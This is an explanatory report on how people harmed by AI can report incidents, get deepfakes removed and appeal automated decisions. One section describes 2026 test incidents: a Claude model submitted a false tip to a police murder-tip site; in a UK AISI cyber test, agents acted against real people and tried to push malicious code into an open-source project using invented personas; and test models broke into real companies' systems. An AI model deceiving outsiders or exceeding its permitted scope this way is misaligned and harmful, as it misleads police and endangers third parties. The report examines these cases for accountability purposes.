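The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, accepts submissions from anyone. Its editors check that the event fits their definition of an incident, group news stories about the same event into one entry, and record who built the system, who used it and who was harmed. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. The increase could reflect more harm, more AI use or more journalists covering AI. Submissions must cite a public account, so someone whose case hasn't been in the news must first write about it publicly. A victim of a sexual deepfake would be unlikely to want to do that.

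The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to search news stories from around the world and sort those that seem to describe an AI incident. This catches events that nobody thought to submit, but it depends on what the press chooses to cover. Hundreds of people wrongly refused a benefit in a small town may never make the news, while one strange chatbot conversation can appear in dozens of papers.

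Americans can also complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. It received about 6.5 million consumer reports of all kinds in 2024. The commission tells people that it can't resolve individual reports, but it shares them with other law enforcers and searches them for patterns.

Wired requested public records of complaints to the commission about ChatGPT and received 200, filed between January 2023 and August 2025. Most were about everyday annoyances such as subscriptions that were hard to cancel. Seven alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to severe delusions, paranoia or spiritual crises. Some people had turned to the commission because they could not reach a person at OpenAI, and Brooks had a similar problem.

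Seven complaints is very few for a product with hundreds of millions of users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With some 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. Most of them were presumably ill for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. Nobody has measured how often ChatGPT seriously worsens such a condition, but if it did so for even one in a thousand of these users, there would be 560 potential complainants, and seven complaints would mean a reporting rate of about 1%. People are also unlikely to report a delusion while they still believe it.

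In September 2025 the commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, especially for children. The order could lead to better products, but it gave nothing to the seven people who had complained, and it isn't clear that their complaints influenced the decision.

### Two cases in which outsiders had to be told

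People can't report an incident they don't know about. In 2026, two AI systems being tested acted on outsiders who didn't know about the tests. Neither case caused serious harm, so they are useful mainly for examining who notified whom.

On 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia's police collect tips. The model filled in the form for a real homicide, leaving the name and contact fields blank. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and added that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

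The police learned of this on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. According to a police statement in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they then searched the site's records and found that the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them. They met Anthropic's representatives and told technology companies to stop their systems from sending false information to the police, but could do little else. If the tip had got through the filter, detectives might have spent those weeks looking for a person who did not exist, or questioning a real one who happened to fit, and the blank contact fields would have left them no way to discover the source.

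Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers this and similar events. Anthropic said that it had notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House. It left the organisations unnamed, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are fair reasons, but without the names, people who use an affected website can't find out that it was affected unless the agency tells them. Similarly, a murder victim's family learns of a notice to the police only if the police pass it on.

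The second case began a week later at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had set AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. The agents also had access to the real internet, and their developers' safeguards against misuse were switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took nearly all of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, the agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

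AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, gives a fairly complete timeline. The agents acted between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, the institute's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. Before publishing its account, the institute told GitHub, which hosts the project, about the incident. GitHub helped it delete what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had dealt with. The institute also contacted other people affected, though it gives no dates for this.

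By then the people under attack had already protected themselves. The maintainer had refused the code, and someone who suspected it was malicious had opened it only on an isolated system. They still benefited from being notified. GitHub could remove the fake accounts, and a user who had downloaded a file could check their computer. The maintainer also learned that the strangers who had been pestering them were a single AI agent. But neither the maintainer nor the other targets had any procedure for getting more than an explanation. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) examined why the model had behaved this way and again reported no real-world harm.

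A week is far better than 81 days, but the comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic because one form among a vast number of test actions doesn't set off an alarm the way a burst of Tor traffic does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, after finding three cases in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests, the company discovered a fourth in August that dated from January. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed this case. It then scanned roughly 481 million and found no others as bad. It notified everyone affected, about seven months after the event in the January case.

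A rule about notice should treat the time an organisation takes to discover an incident separately from the time it then takes to tell people. Discovery depends on how well the organisation monitors its systems, and a deadline can't do much about an incident nobody has found. Once the organisation has found an incident, how long it waits to tell people is almost entirely its own choice.

None of the laws in the table seems to have required any of these notices. The false tip in Philadelphia injured nobody, so it falls outside California's definition. The maintainer's case also injured nobody, and it happened in a government test. European data protection law offers a model. A company that suffers a serious data breach generally has 72 hours to tell the authority, and if the breach puts people at high risk, it must also tell them without undue delay. AI incident laws could copy the duty to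 tell the people at risk, with exceptions where notice would expose an unfixed weakness.

### What pilots get in return for a report

People who design incident systems for AI often cite the US Aviation Safety Reporting System as the model to copy. It grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

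The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses pilots and can punish them, set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to their regulator, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over anyone's licence, took over receiving the reports. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin attendant who makes or sees a mistake sends NASA a form with their name and telephone number on a detachable strip. At least two analysts, typically retired pilots or controllers, read the form and may ring the reporter with questions. They then return the strip, date-stamped as proof of filing, and remove details that could identify anyone.

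The aviation regulator waives the fine or suspension a pilot might have faced in exchange for an honest report. The pilot must file within ten days, and the violation must have been unintentional. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or anyone the regulator has found in violation in the previous five years. The regulator can still put the violation on record if it learns of it some other way. NASA, which receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, sends urgent warnings to people who can fix a hazard, publishes lessons in a monthly newsletter called *Callback*, and puts the reports in a public database.

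In AI, the closest equivalent to the pilot is the person who built or ran the system. AISI's account of its own failed test reads quite like a pilot's report. The institute admits that it left internet access open, that it had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran, and that some of its instructions wrongly led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution. Other testers can learn from these mistakes. An engineer at a private company who made the same mistakes would have good reason to keep quiet. An independent body might well change that if it could receive the report, remove the names and protect the engineer from punishment.

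The comparison works much less well for victims. Immunity is useful to pilots because they may be reporting their own mistakes. A woman who reports that a chatbot encouraged her son's delusions is not admitting to anything, so a waiver does not help her. Removing her identity from the report would hurt her, because once an analyst has returned the identification strip, nobody can send her an answer or connect her to a remedy. NASA's reporting system was never expected to compensate passengers. Injured passengers claim against the airline, and on international flights a treaty makes the airline pay up to a set limit without proof of fault. The reporting system can leave out redress because passengers can get it elsewhere, which people harmed by AI often cannot.

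Pilots also have a personal interest in fixing hazards because they fly on the aircraft themselves. Staff at a tenant-screening company face no comparable risk from a bad score. Immunity for companies, as opposed to individuals, would serve the public poorly if a firm could avoid a penalty by reporting misconduct that was about to be discovered. Aviation gives its waiver to individuals and preserves victims' right to sue, and an AI scheme should do the same.

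NASA's independence is the feature of aviation incident reporting most worth copying for harmed people. Students who had seen their university dismiss assaults were more afraid of how it would treat them, and users of AI products probably feel something similar about a company's own complaints desk. An outside body could take a report, keep the complainant's details in a case file so that someone can answer her, and release only an anonymous version for research. This body would need the power to make the company reply, which NASA has never needed.

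### Researchers who find the flaw first

Sometimes an outsider discovers a problem before it hurts anybody. In 2023 researchers found that when they asked a version of ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, it eventually started printing passages from its training data, including real people's contact details. They told OpenAI and gave it time to respond before they published.

In software security, researchers customarily report a weakness privately to the company, which usually has about 90 days to fix it. Many companies pay a reward and promise not to sue. AI companies run such programmes, but these have tended to cover conventional security holes or attempts to get round a model's safeguards. A researcher who finds that a model gives worse medical advice to women may have nowhere to send the evidence. Testing for such flaws can also break a company's terms of use, and the company may then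 close the researcher's account.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies for a legal safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue over good-faith research, and a technical one, which would protect researchers from losing their accounts. Hundreds of people signed an accompanying open letter. In 2025 a larger group led by Longpre published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes with a wide scope, and a centre that passes each report to every company concerned. The centre matters because a trick that works on one company's model often also works on its competitors' models.

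Because anyone caught misusing a model could claim to have been doing research, the proposals make protection conditional on rules of conduct, such as avoiding harm to real users, respecting their privacy and reporting a flaw before publishing it. A company would still have to decide who had followed the rules, so Longpre and colleagues suggested in 2024 that independent parties could vet researchers or review suspended accounts. American law offers researchers only limited protection. Since 2022 federal prosecutors have had a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers with hacking, but companies can still sue, and it's unclear how far "security" extends to bias or bad advice. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research into AI bias and similar flaws, partly because it thought researchers' difficulties came mostly from sources other than the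 copyright rule in question.

These protections would help some victims indirectly, because a researcher can show a pattern that no single complainant could see, such as the age discrimination in iTutorGroup's hiring software. They would do less for a user who gathers evidence herself. If she repeats a harmful exchange with a chatbot to prove that it happens, she may break the same terms of use that a researcher might, and the company could close the account that contains her original conversation. A safe harbour should cover people documenting their own complaints, and a company should preserve a complainant's records even if it suspends her account.

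## Removing sexual deepfakes and other intimate images

Someone who finds a sexual deepfake of herself online usually wants the site to delete it before more people see it. American law long gave her little help. Almost every state had a law against sharing intimate images without consent, but those laws were mostly for punishing the person who posted the image, if anyone could identify him. The site hosting it could decide whether to take it down. Since 19 May 2026, the federal *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) has required platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) on request, whether it is real or AI-generated.

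### What the Act requires

The Act makes knowingly publishing such images a federal crime, with up to two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor. The court must also order the offender to pay the victim restitution. A separate section creates the redress channel. It covers websites and apps that serve the public and mainly carry what their users post, as well as sites that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images, whoever supplies them. Email and broadband providers are exempt, and so are sites that mostly publish material they chose themselves, such as a newspaper with a comments page.

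Suppose a nurse learns that someone has posted a fake nude of her on a forum she has never joined. She, or someone she authorises, must send the forum a written request containing:

- a signature, which can be electronic
- enough information to find the image, such as its web address
- a short statement that she believes in good faith that the image is nonconsensual, with any details that help the forum confirm this
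- a way to contact her.

She doesn't need an account, because the right belongs to any identifiable person shown in the image. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces this section, tells platforms in its business guide to give people without accounts an easy way to file. She also doesn't have to name whoever posted the image.

The forum must remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours of receiving a valid request. It must also make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove known identical copies, so the nurse shouldn't have to report each one. The law firm Orrick notes in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) that it is unclear how hard a platform has to look. A forum that never searches could argue that it does not know of any copies.

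A safe harbour protects platforms from liability for taking an image down in good faith, based on facts that make unlawful publication apparent, even if the image turns out to be lawful. A platform that leaves images up risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, which goes to the government. The Act does not let the nurse sue the forum, so the only remedy it gives her is removal.

The Act may not help a victim if the fake shows her in a bikini. It takes its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 law, which covers bare genitals, bare female nipples and sexual acts, among other things. A picture can humiliate someone without meeting that definition. It's also unclear whether the takedown section covers crude fakes. The criminal section applies only to fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from a real picture, but the takedown section does not repeat that condition.

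### Enforcement since May 2026

The FTC asks platforms for more than the Act does. Its guide tells them to give every request an identifying number, make its progress easy to follow, and tell the person whether they removed the image and, if not, why. It also suggests letting people file directly from the photo or video. *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley, describes guidance of this kind as going beyond the plain text of the statute, so a platform that leaves out tracking numbers may not be breaking the law. But a number and a time stamp would help the nurse prove when her 48 hours began, which would otherwise be difficult.

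According to Orrick, the commission wrote to at least 15 large technology companies on 11 May to remind them of the deadline. On 19 May it opened TakeItDown.ftc.gov, where people can report platforms that ignore a removal request or have no way to make one. The next day it sent warnings to a dozen companies. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026) identifies them as sites offering to undress people in photos. The commission said in the letters that the sites appeared to have no removal process, but it made no formal finding. Federal prosecutors in New York also announced two arrests under the criminal section.

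Orrick's account of the first month lists no lawsuit or penalty against a platform. Advocates told Axios, in *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026), that companies would not comply properly until someone took them to court. In September the commission published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) for people still waiting after 48 hours. Reporting a platform may help the commission build a case, but it does not oblige the commission to get the image removed.

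In *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, journalists at Indicator looked for a way to report deepfake nudes on 16 platforms between 12 and 19 May. They found one on every platform except Apple's App Store, but some were hard to find. Bluesky's, for example, was under "Adult content", and only logged-in users could reach it. The journalists found no link that worked without logging in for five of the 16 platforms, though two of the five said they would open reporting to everyone on 19 May. They did not test whether any platform removed reported images.

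Victims also have to find the form. Indicator describes a student's review which found that ads for paid removal services could push the official forms down the search results. Some people who sell help to victims are dishonest. In October, a federal court temporarily halted the business of Digital Forensics at the request of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC (2026) alleges that the firm misled victims of sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish intimate images, into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks.

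The Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, how many they grant or how long they take. Techdirt (2026), a technology news site, has called on platforms to tell the public how the process is working. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell which platforms remove images promptly and which ignore requests.

### The 2024 test of X

A test of X, formerly Twitter, is the best evidence of how a platform treats these complaints when no law compels it to act. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, used AI to make nude pictures of five fictional women. They used facial recognition software and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They then posted all five pictures from each of ten new accounts, making 50 posts.

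The researchers reported 25 of the posts under X's policy against non-consensual nudity, writing as the women shown. About a week later they reported the other 25 as copyright infringements. The two sets of requests were otherwise similar, and all asked X to remove the picture immediately. The researchers then watched the posts for three weeks.

| | Reported as non-consensual nudity | Reported as copyright infringement |
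|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Removed within three weeks | 0 | 25 |
| Average time to removal | – | 20.3 hours |
| Posting accounts suspended | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the law. In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), Li Qiwei, who led the study, says, "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a host that ignores a valid copyright notice can lose its protection from lawsuits, whereas X's nudity policy was only a promise.

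The test was small, and the two groups of reports differed in more than their legal basis. In a trial run, X had asked for more information when a copyright report was brief, so the researchers made the copyright reports in the study longer. X's nudity form also asked for official identification, which the researchers couldn't provide because the women in the pictures were fictional. If X was discarding reports it couldn't verify, a real victim with identification might have done better, although X never asked the researchers for anything further. The posts had only about eight views each, and X may give priority to images that are spreading. X also took down all the pictures of one woman within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals were not 25 separate decisions. But none of this easily explains why X didn't respond to any of the 25 nudity reports.

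Copyright was never a good substitute for a privacy law. It belongs to whoever took the photo, so a victim can use it against a leaked selfie but not against a picture taken by an ex-partner. X also passed the complainant's name, email and street address to whoever had posted the image, possibly a stalker. *A Law of One's Own* (2024), by the same team, argues against relying on copyright and notes that Congress designed the law to protect copyright holders.

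X now has an option labelled "Report content under the US Take It Down Act", so victims can file complaints there that are backed by federal law. It is uncertain whether this will work as well as copyright, because copyright owners can sue the platform themselves, while victims of NCII have to rely on the FTC. If X ignored 25 valid requests today and each counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be about $1.3 million, which a large platform could afford. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, told Indicator that she expects uneven enforcement, with few consequences for platforms close to the administration, particularly X. Repeating the 2024 test under the new law would be the obvious way to check whether it works as well as copyright.

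While preparing their study, Li and colleagues also found that when two posts contained the same picture, reporting one left the other online. The duty to remove known identical copies should fix this if the platform can recognise them.

### How hashing stops re-uploads

Platforms recognise copies of an image by its hash, a short string of characters that software computes from the file. The same file always produces the same hash, which is too short to contain the picture.

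StopNCII, a service run by the British charity SWGfL, uses hashes to block intimate images of adults on many sites at once. The person selects the image on her own phone or computer, which computes the hash and sends only the hash to StopNCII. StopNCII shares it with participating companies, which compare it with what their users upload. She can do this before anyone has posted the image, for example when a former partner is threatening to post it. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs a similar service, Take It Down, for images of people under 18. The FTC encourages platforms to share hashes of the images they remove with both services, but the Act does not require them to.

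Exact hashes match only identical files. MD5, an old and widely used method, turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into a string that begins 9e107d9d. Adding a full stop to the sentence changes the beginning to e4d909c2. Saving a photo at slightly lower quality also changes its hash completely, so people can easily evade exact matching, even by accident.

Perceptual hashes describe roughly what a picture looks like. Suppose software shrinks a picture to nine squares and writes 1 for each square brighter than average and 0 for the others. If the brightness values are 200, 180, 90, 60, 150, 40, 30, 170 and 80, the average is about 111 and the hash is 110 010 010. Suppose the software also treats two pictures as a match if their hashes differ by at most one digit.

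| Version of the picture | Hash | Digits that differ | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 110 010 010 | – | – |
| Every square brightened by 20 | 110 010 010 | 0 | Yes |
| White sticker over the last square | 110 010 011 | 1 | Yes |
| Flipped left to right | 011 010 010 | 2 | No |

Real systems use longer hashes. PDQ, an open-source method from Meta, produces hashes of 256 binary digits, and Meta suggests counting two pictures as a match if their hashes differ in at most 31 digits. Software can also check for flipped versions, but it can't anticipate every edit, and Li and colleagues warn that people can get edited copies past these filters. Allowing more digits to differ would catch more of those copies, but it would also match more innocent pictures.

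Hashing can't catch a new fake. If someone feeds the same holiday photo into an image generator again, the new picture will have a different pose or background, and its hash won't resemble any on the list. The Act has a similar gap, because it covers only identical copies. If someone crops the removed picture and posts it again, the nurse may have to file another request and wait up to 48 more hours. She must also approach every site separately. Li told Hindi that the law leaves survivors searching for their own abusive content, documenting it, reporting it and starting again when it reappears elsewhere.

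### When the platform makes the image

Takedown rules are normally written for images that a user makes and a platform hosts. Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, does not fit this pattern. On X, which Musk also controls, a user can reply to someone's photo and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok posts the result publicly in the same thread. Making and sharing a sexual deepfake used to require a special tool, a photo, a private place to generate the fake and somewhere to post it, but with Grok it took only one public message.

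The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced millions of sexualised images of real people, including some of children, within weeks of xAI introducing image editing in December 2025. On 9 January 2026, X restricted Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers. Five days later, it announced technical limits meant to stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing.

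The limits did not stop the abuse. For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. In roughly 50,000 of these, Grok produced an image that the researchers could still retrieve. They confirmed that in 1,526 of those (about 3%), a user had asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and got it. They could not tell whether this was an improvement, because they had no comparable figures from before January. One person reviewed the conversations a model had flagged, so the count depends on that person's judgement and misses anything the model overlooked.

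About 81% of the people targeted looked feminine. Fontana and colleagues classed nearly a quarter as private individuals, but that share is a rough guess because their method put people in the right category of fame only 52% of the time.

Many of these images probably fall outside the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Users asked for more revealing clothing in 60% of the conversations and for a sexualised outfit, such as a bunny suit, in 54%. Only 42% involved removing clothes or increasing nudity, a category that includes unbuttoning a shirt. (The categories overlap.) A woman whom Grok has shown in transparent latex may have a right to removal, but one shown in a bikini probably does not and would have to rely on X's own rules.

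Removing one picture also doesn't stop Grok from making another. Fontana and colleagues found that 170 users who made repeated requests were responsible for 56% of the cases, and nine users for 20%. Suspending those users would do more than deleting their pictures one at a time. X could also hash a photo that a victim complains about and refuse to edit it again, although someone could get round this by using a different photo of her.

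Regulators have treated Grok as a design problem. In early 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, also began an investigation. Either investigation could lead to a large fine and a safer product, but it would not decide an individual woman's complaint. In the United States, Minnesota passed a law against "nudification" technology, and xAI sued in July to block it. Mike Masnick, Techdirt's editor, has no sympathy for the company but thinks the law is so broad that it is clearly unconstitutional.

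Victims have sued for compensation. By July, according to Techdirt, a number of people were suing xAI over images that Grok had made, and xAI was suing one of its users. Police had also arrested people for using Grok to make sexual images of children, in some cases after X reported them. American law generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The victims have a stronger argument than usual because xAI's own system made the images, but the company can blame the users who asked for them.

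Outsiders can do little to check whether X's safeguards work. In late 2025 Fontana and colleagues applied for research access to X's data under the Digital Services Act, and X refused. They instead collected the conversations through ten accounts of their own, and they concede that doing so probably broke X's rules.

### Takedown rules in the EU and Australia

The European Union and Australia both require platforms to deal with reports of intimate images, but they divide the work differently.

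| | United States | European Union | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the complaint | The platform | The platform | The eSafety Commissioner, a government regulator |
| Deadline for removal | 48 hours after a valid request | No fixed limit, but the platform must act in a timely way | Usually 24 hours after a formal notice from the Commissioner |
| What the person who posted it can do | Nothing under the Act | Get reasons, appeal to most platforms, then go to an outside dispute body | Ask for a review of the Commissioner's decision, including by a tribunal |

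European platforms must also temporarily stop processing reports from people who often file clearly unfounded ones. Australia's system suits victims best in one important respect, because an official decides whether the image qualifies and then deals with the platform, so the victim doesn't have to argue with a company that can ignore her. The Australian definition is also wider and includes, for example, a picture of a woman without the headscarf she always wears in public. However, the 24 hours start only when the Commissioner issues a notice, so a victim may wait longer if the office is busy.

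The British government has proposed a 48-hour limit like the American one. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, says the special takedown tools that some platforms offer are voluntary, and cites the test of X as a reason to doubt them.

### False requests and over-removal

The features that make the American channel quick for victims also make it easy to abuse. Anyone can sign a request claiming to be the person in a picture. A vindictive ex-partner could use one to remove photos that a sex worker willingly published and earned money from. Techdirt points out that the Act has no penalty for bad-faith requests and no procedure for users to appeal a removal or get their post restored. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that NCII is a serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship".

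The critics' main argument is that platforms have an incentive to remove anything doubtful. Suppose a moderator is 99% sure that a reported picture is consensual. If leaving up a nonconsensual one costs the platform $53,088, keeping this picture has an expected cost of about $531 (1% of the penalty), while removing it costs almost nothing. The expected cost is lower in practice, since the commission won't discover every violation or always seek the maximum, but the incentive remains. Platforms also have little time to investigate, because they must decide within 48 hours. Pfefferkorn calls the result "shoot first, ask questions never", and worries about trans people, sex workers and political speech. President Trump gave critics some support when he told Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too."

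The safe harbour is narrower than critics sometimes suggest, because it requires good faith and facts that make the unlawful publication apparent. But these limits probably won't restrain platforms much, since American users can rarely win a lawsuit over a deleted post even when the safe harbour doesn't apply.

The test of X provides some evidence for the critics. X removed 25 pictures and temporarily suspended five accounts after receiving complaints from invented copyright owners. The pictures were made by an AI model, and American law generally gives no copyright in images made entirely by AI. X had no obvious way of knowing that the owners were invented or that the pictures were AI-generated, but it acted without finding out. Copyright law also has safeguards that the TAKE IT DOWN Act lacks, including liability for knowingly false claims and a counter-notice process that lets people ask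 for their posts to be restored. If platforms remove doubtful material even with those safeguards, they are likely to do so under the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

Defenders of the deadline reply that slow removal is nearly worthless. Li and colleagues cite research showing that attention to online content peaks within about 30 hours, so even a platform that meets the 48-hour limit may remove an image after most of its audience has seen it. Later removal still has some value, since an employer might search for the woman's name years afterwards. But if a platform took two weeks to weigh the evidence, the image would have time to spread to places where she could never trace it.

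This is a good argument for removing the image first, but not for denying the person who posted it a hearing afterwards. A platform could take the image down within 48 hours, tell the poster, and let them object while it stays down. Copying the copyright procedure would be a mistake, because after an objection the host normally restores the material unless the complainant goes to court, and few victims can afford that. Instead, a reviewer could examine the objection without giving the poster the victim's name or address. Congress could also penalise people who knowingly file false requests. This wouldn't slow down other requests as long as victims who make honest mistakes have nothing to fear.

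Nobody has published figures on how often platforms remove lawful pictures under the Act. Over-removal may well happen on sites run by large companies, which have money and a reputation to lose, and under-removal on sites devoted to deepfakes, which may ignore every request. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) studied three forums where people make such images and, as Fontana and colleagues summarise it, found that new American regulation had not suppressed the activity. The paper appeared three months before the takedown duty began, so it can't show whether that duty works, but it does suggest that the threat of prison alone did not deter these users.

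## Appealing decisions made by automated systems

When a platform removes someone's lawful photo, that person wants it put back. A patient whose insurer has refused to pay for treatment also wants a new decision, as does a tenant rejected because of a screening score.

An appeal can work only if the person knows about the decision and, if software made it, knows that too. She also needs the reasons for the decision, so that she doesn't have to guess what to argue, and a way to submit evidence the system did not have. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, and a successful appeal must lead to a remedy, such as restoring the payment or account she lost. Mary Louis, the Massachusetts tenant, knew about her score and offered new evidence, but the property company would not reconsider.

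### What European law provides

Three EU laws give people some of what an appeal needs.

| | GDPR | AI Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Fully automated ones with serious effects | Those based on high-risk AI, even if a person takes part | Platforms' decisions about posts and accounts |
| Notice that a system was involved | Yes | From December 2027 | Yes |
| Reasons | Information about the logic used | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The facts and the rule the platform relied on |
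| Chance to add evidence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reviewer | A human at the organisation | None | Platform staff, then an outside body that can only recommend |
| Remedy | A new decision, if the reviewer agrees | None | Restoration or removal, if the platform agrees |

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make them if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if another law allows them and provides safeguards. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person bring in a human, give their view and contest the decision.

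Article 22's main weakness is the word "solely", because an organisation can argue that a member of staff made the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this argument in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that an agency itself makes an automated decision when it computes a score on which a lender "draws strongly". In Europe, a company like SafeRent would therefore find it harder to argue that it only supplied a score and the landlord decided.

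In February 2025 the same court ruled on what explanation people are owed. A phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of how the system had used their data, and a copy of the formula would not be enough. It suggested that an organisation could explain how different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

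A separate proposal to amend the GDPR, still before the European Parliament in August 2026, would make it easier for companies to justify fully automated decisions in contracts.

#### Does the AI Act's right to an explanation apply yet?

Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person ask for an explanation of a decision that rests on a high-risk AI system, such as one used in hiring or lending. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unofficial guide, notes that the duty to explain falls on the "deployer", the organisation using the system, not the company that built it, so a rejected job applicant would ask the employer. Article 86 covers more decisions than the GDPR in one respect. Kowalski (2026) explains in *AI Act* that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system can be high-risk even if a human takes part in the decision. But Article 86 gives the applicant only an explanation, so she needs another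 law to get the decision changed.

The same question of timing arises for Article 86 as for the duty to report serious incidents. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept Article 86's start date at August 2026 but postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, which apply to hiring and lending software only from December 2027.

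The Omnibus also postponed the duty to tell people that such a system is helping to decide about them, and few people will ask for an explanation of a system they don't know is being used. According to the amended text in *AI Act Documents*, the Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed sections take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. An employer could argue that hiring software it bought in 2025 will stay outside Article 86 until the supplier redesigns it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

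An applicant can cite Article 86 today, but it isn't a reliable basis for her request before December 2027, and perhaps not even then if the software is old. The GDPR is a safer one. Enforcement is also uneven. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that several countries have yet to appoint all the authorities that will supervise AI systems.

### A content appeal from start to finish

In December 2025 a photographer in Czechia complained that Facebook had removed an artistic nude. The nipples were blurred, as Facebook's owner, Meta, requires. The Digital Services Act gives someone in this position two routes.

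When a platform removes a user's photo, it must tell the user why and whether it used automation. Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act then gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the answer, so software can't decide the complaint alone, and the platform must reverse its decision if the complaint shows it was wrong. People who report a post can use the same procedure if the platform leaves it up. The smallest platforms are exempt. According to the European Commission, users contested about 165 million decisions through these internal procedures in roughly two years, and platforms reversed about 30% of them.

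Article 21 lets the photographer take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified. He doesn't have to complain to the platform first. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes how one such body works. He fills in a short form, and staff check that the case is within their remit, which excludes impersonation, hacked accounts and copyright. They ask the platform for the removed photo, then decide whether the platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account. The photographer won, and the body recommended that Facebook show the picture only to adults. Meta restored it in March 2026.

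Between April 2025 and March 2026, the centre received more than 24,000 disputes, about half of them eligible. It made roughly 10,300 decisions, which took 65 days on average. Staff had seen the content in only 2,907 cases, and they disagreed with the platform in 59% of those.

| What the platform did | Cases in which staff saw the content | Share in which they disagreed with the platform |
|---|---|---|
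| Suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Left up content that someone had reported | More than 2,100 | 63% |

In the other 7,378 cases, 72% of the total, the platform did not send the content within 30 days and the centre found for the user by default. Most of these cases concerned suspended accounts. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension disputes. According to Appeals Centre Europe, platforms sometimes say that they can't find the post, or send something of little use, such as the text of the user's profile. A default decision is of limited value to the user because nobody has examined whether the suspension was right and the platform is free to ignore the result.

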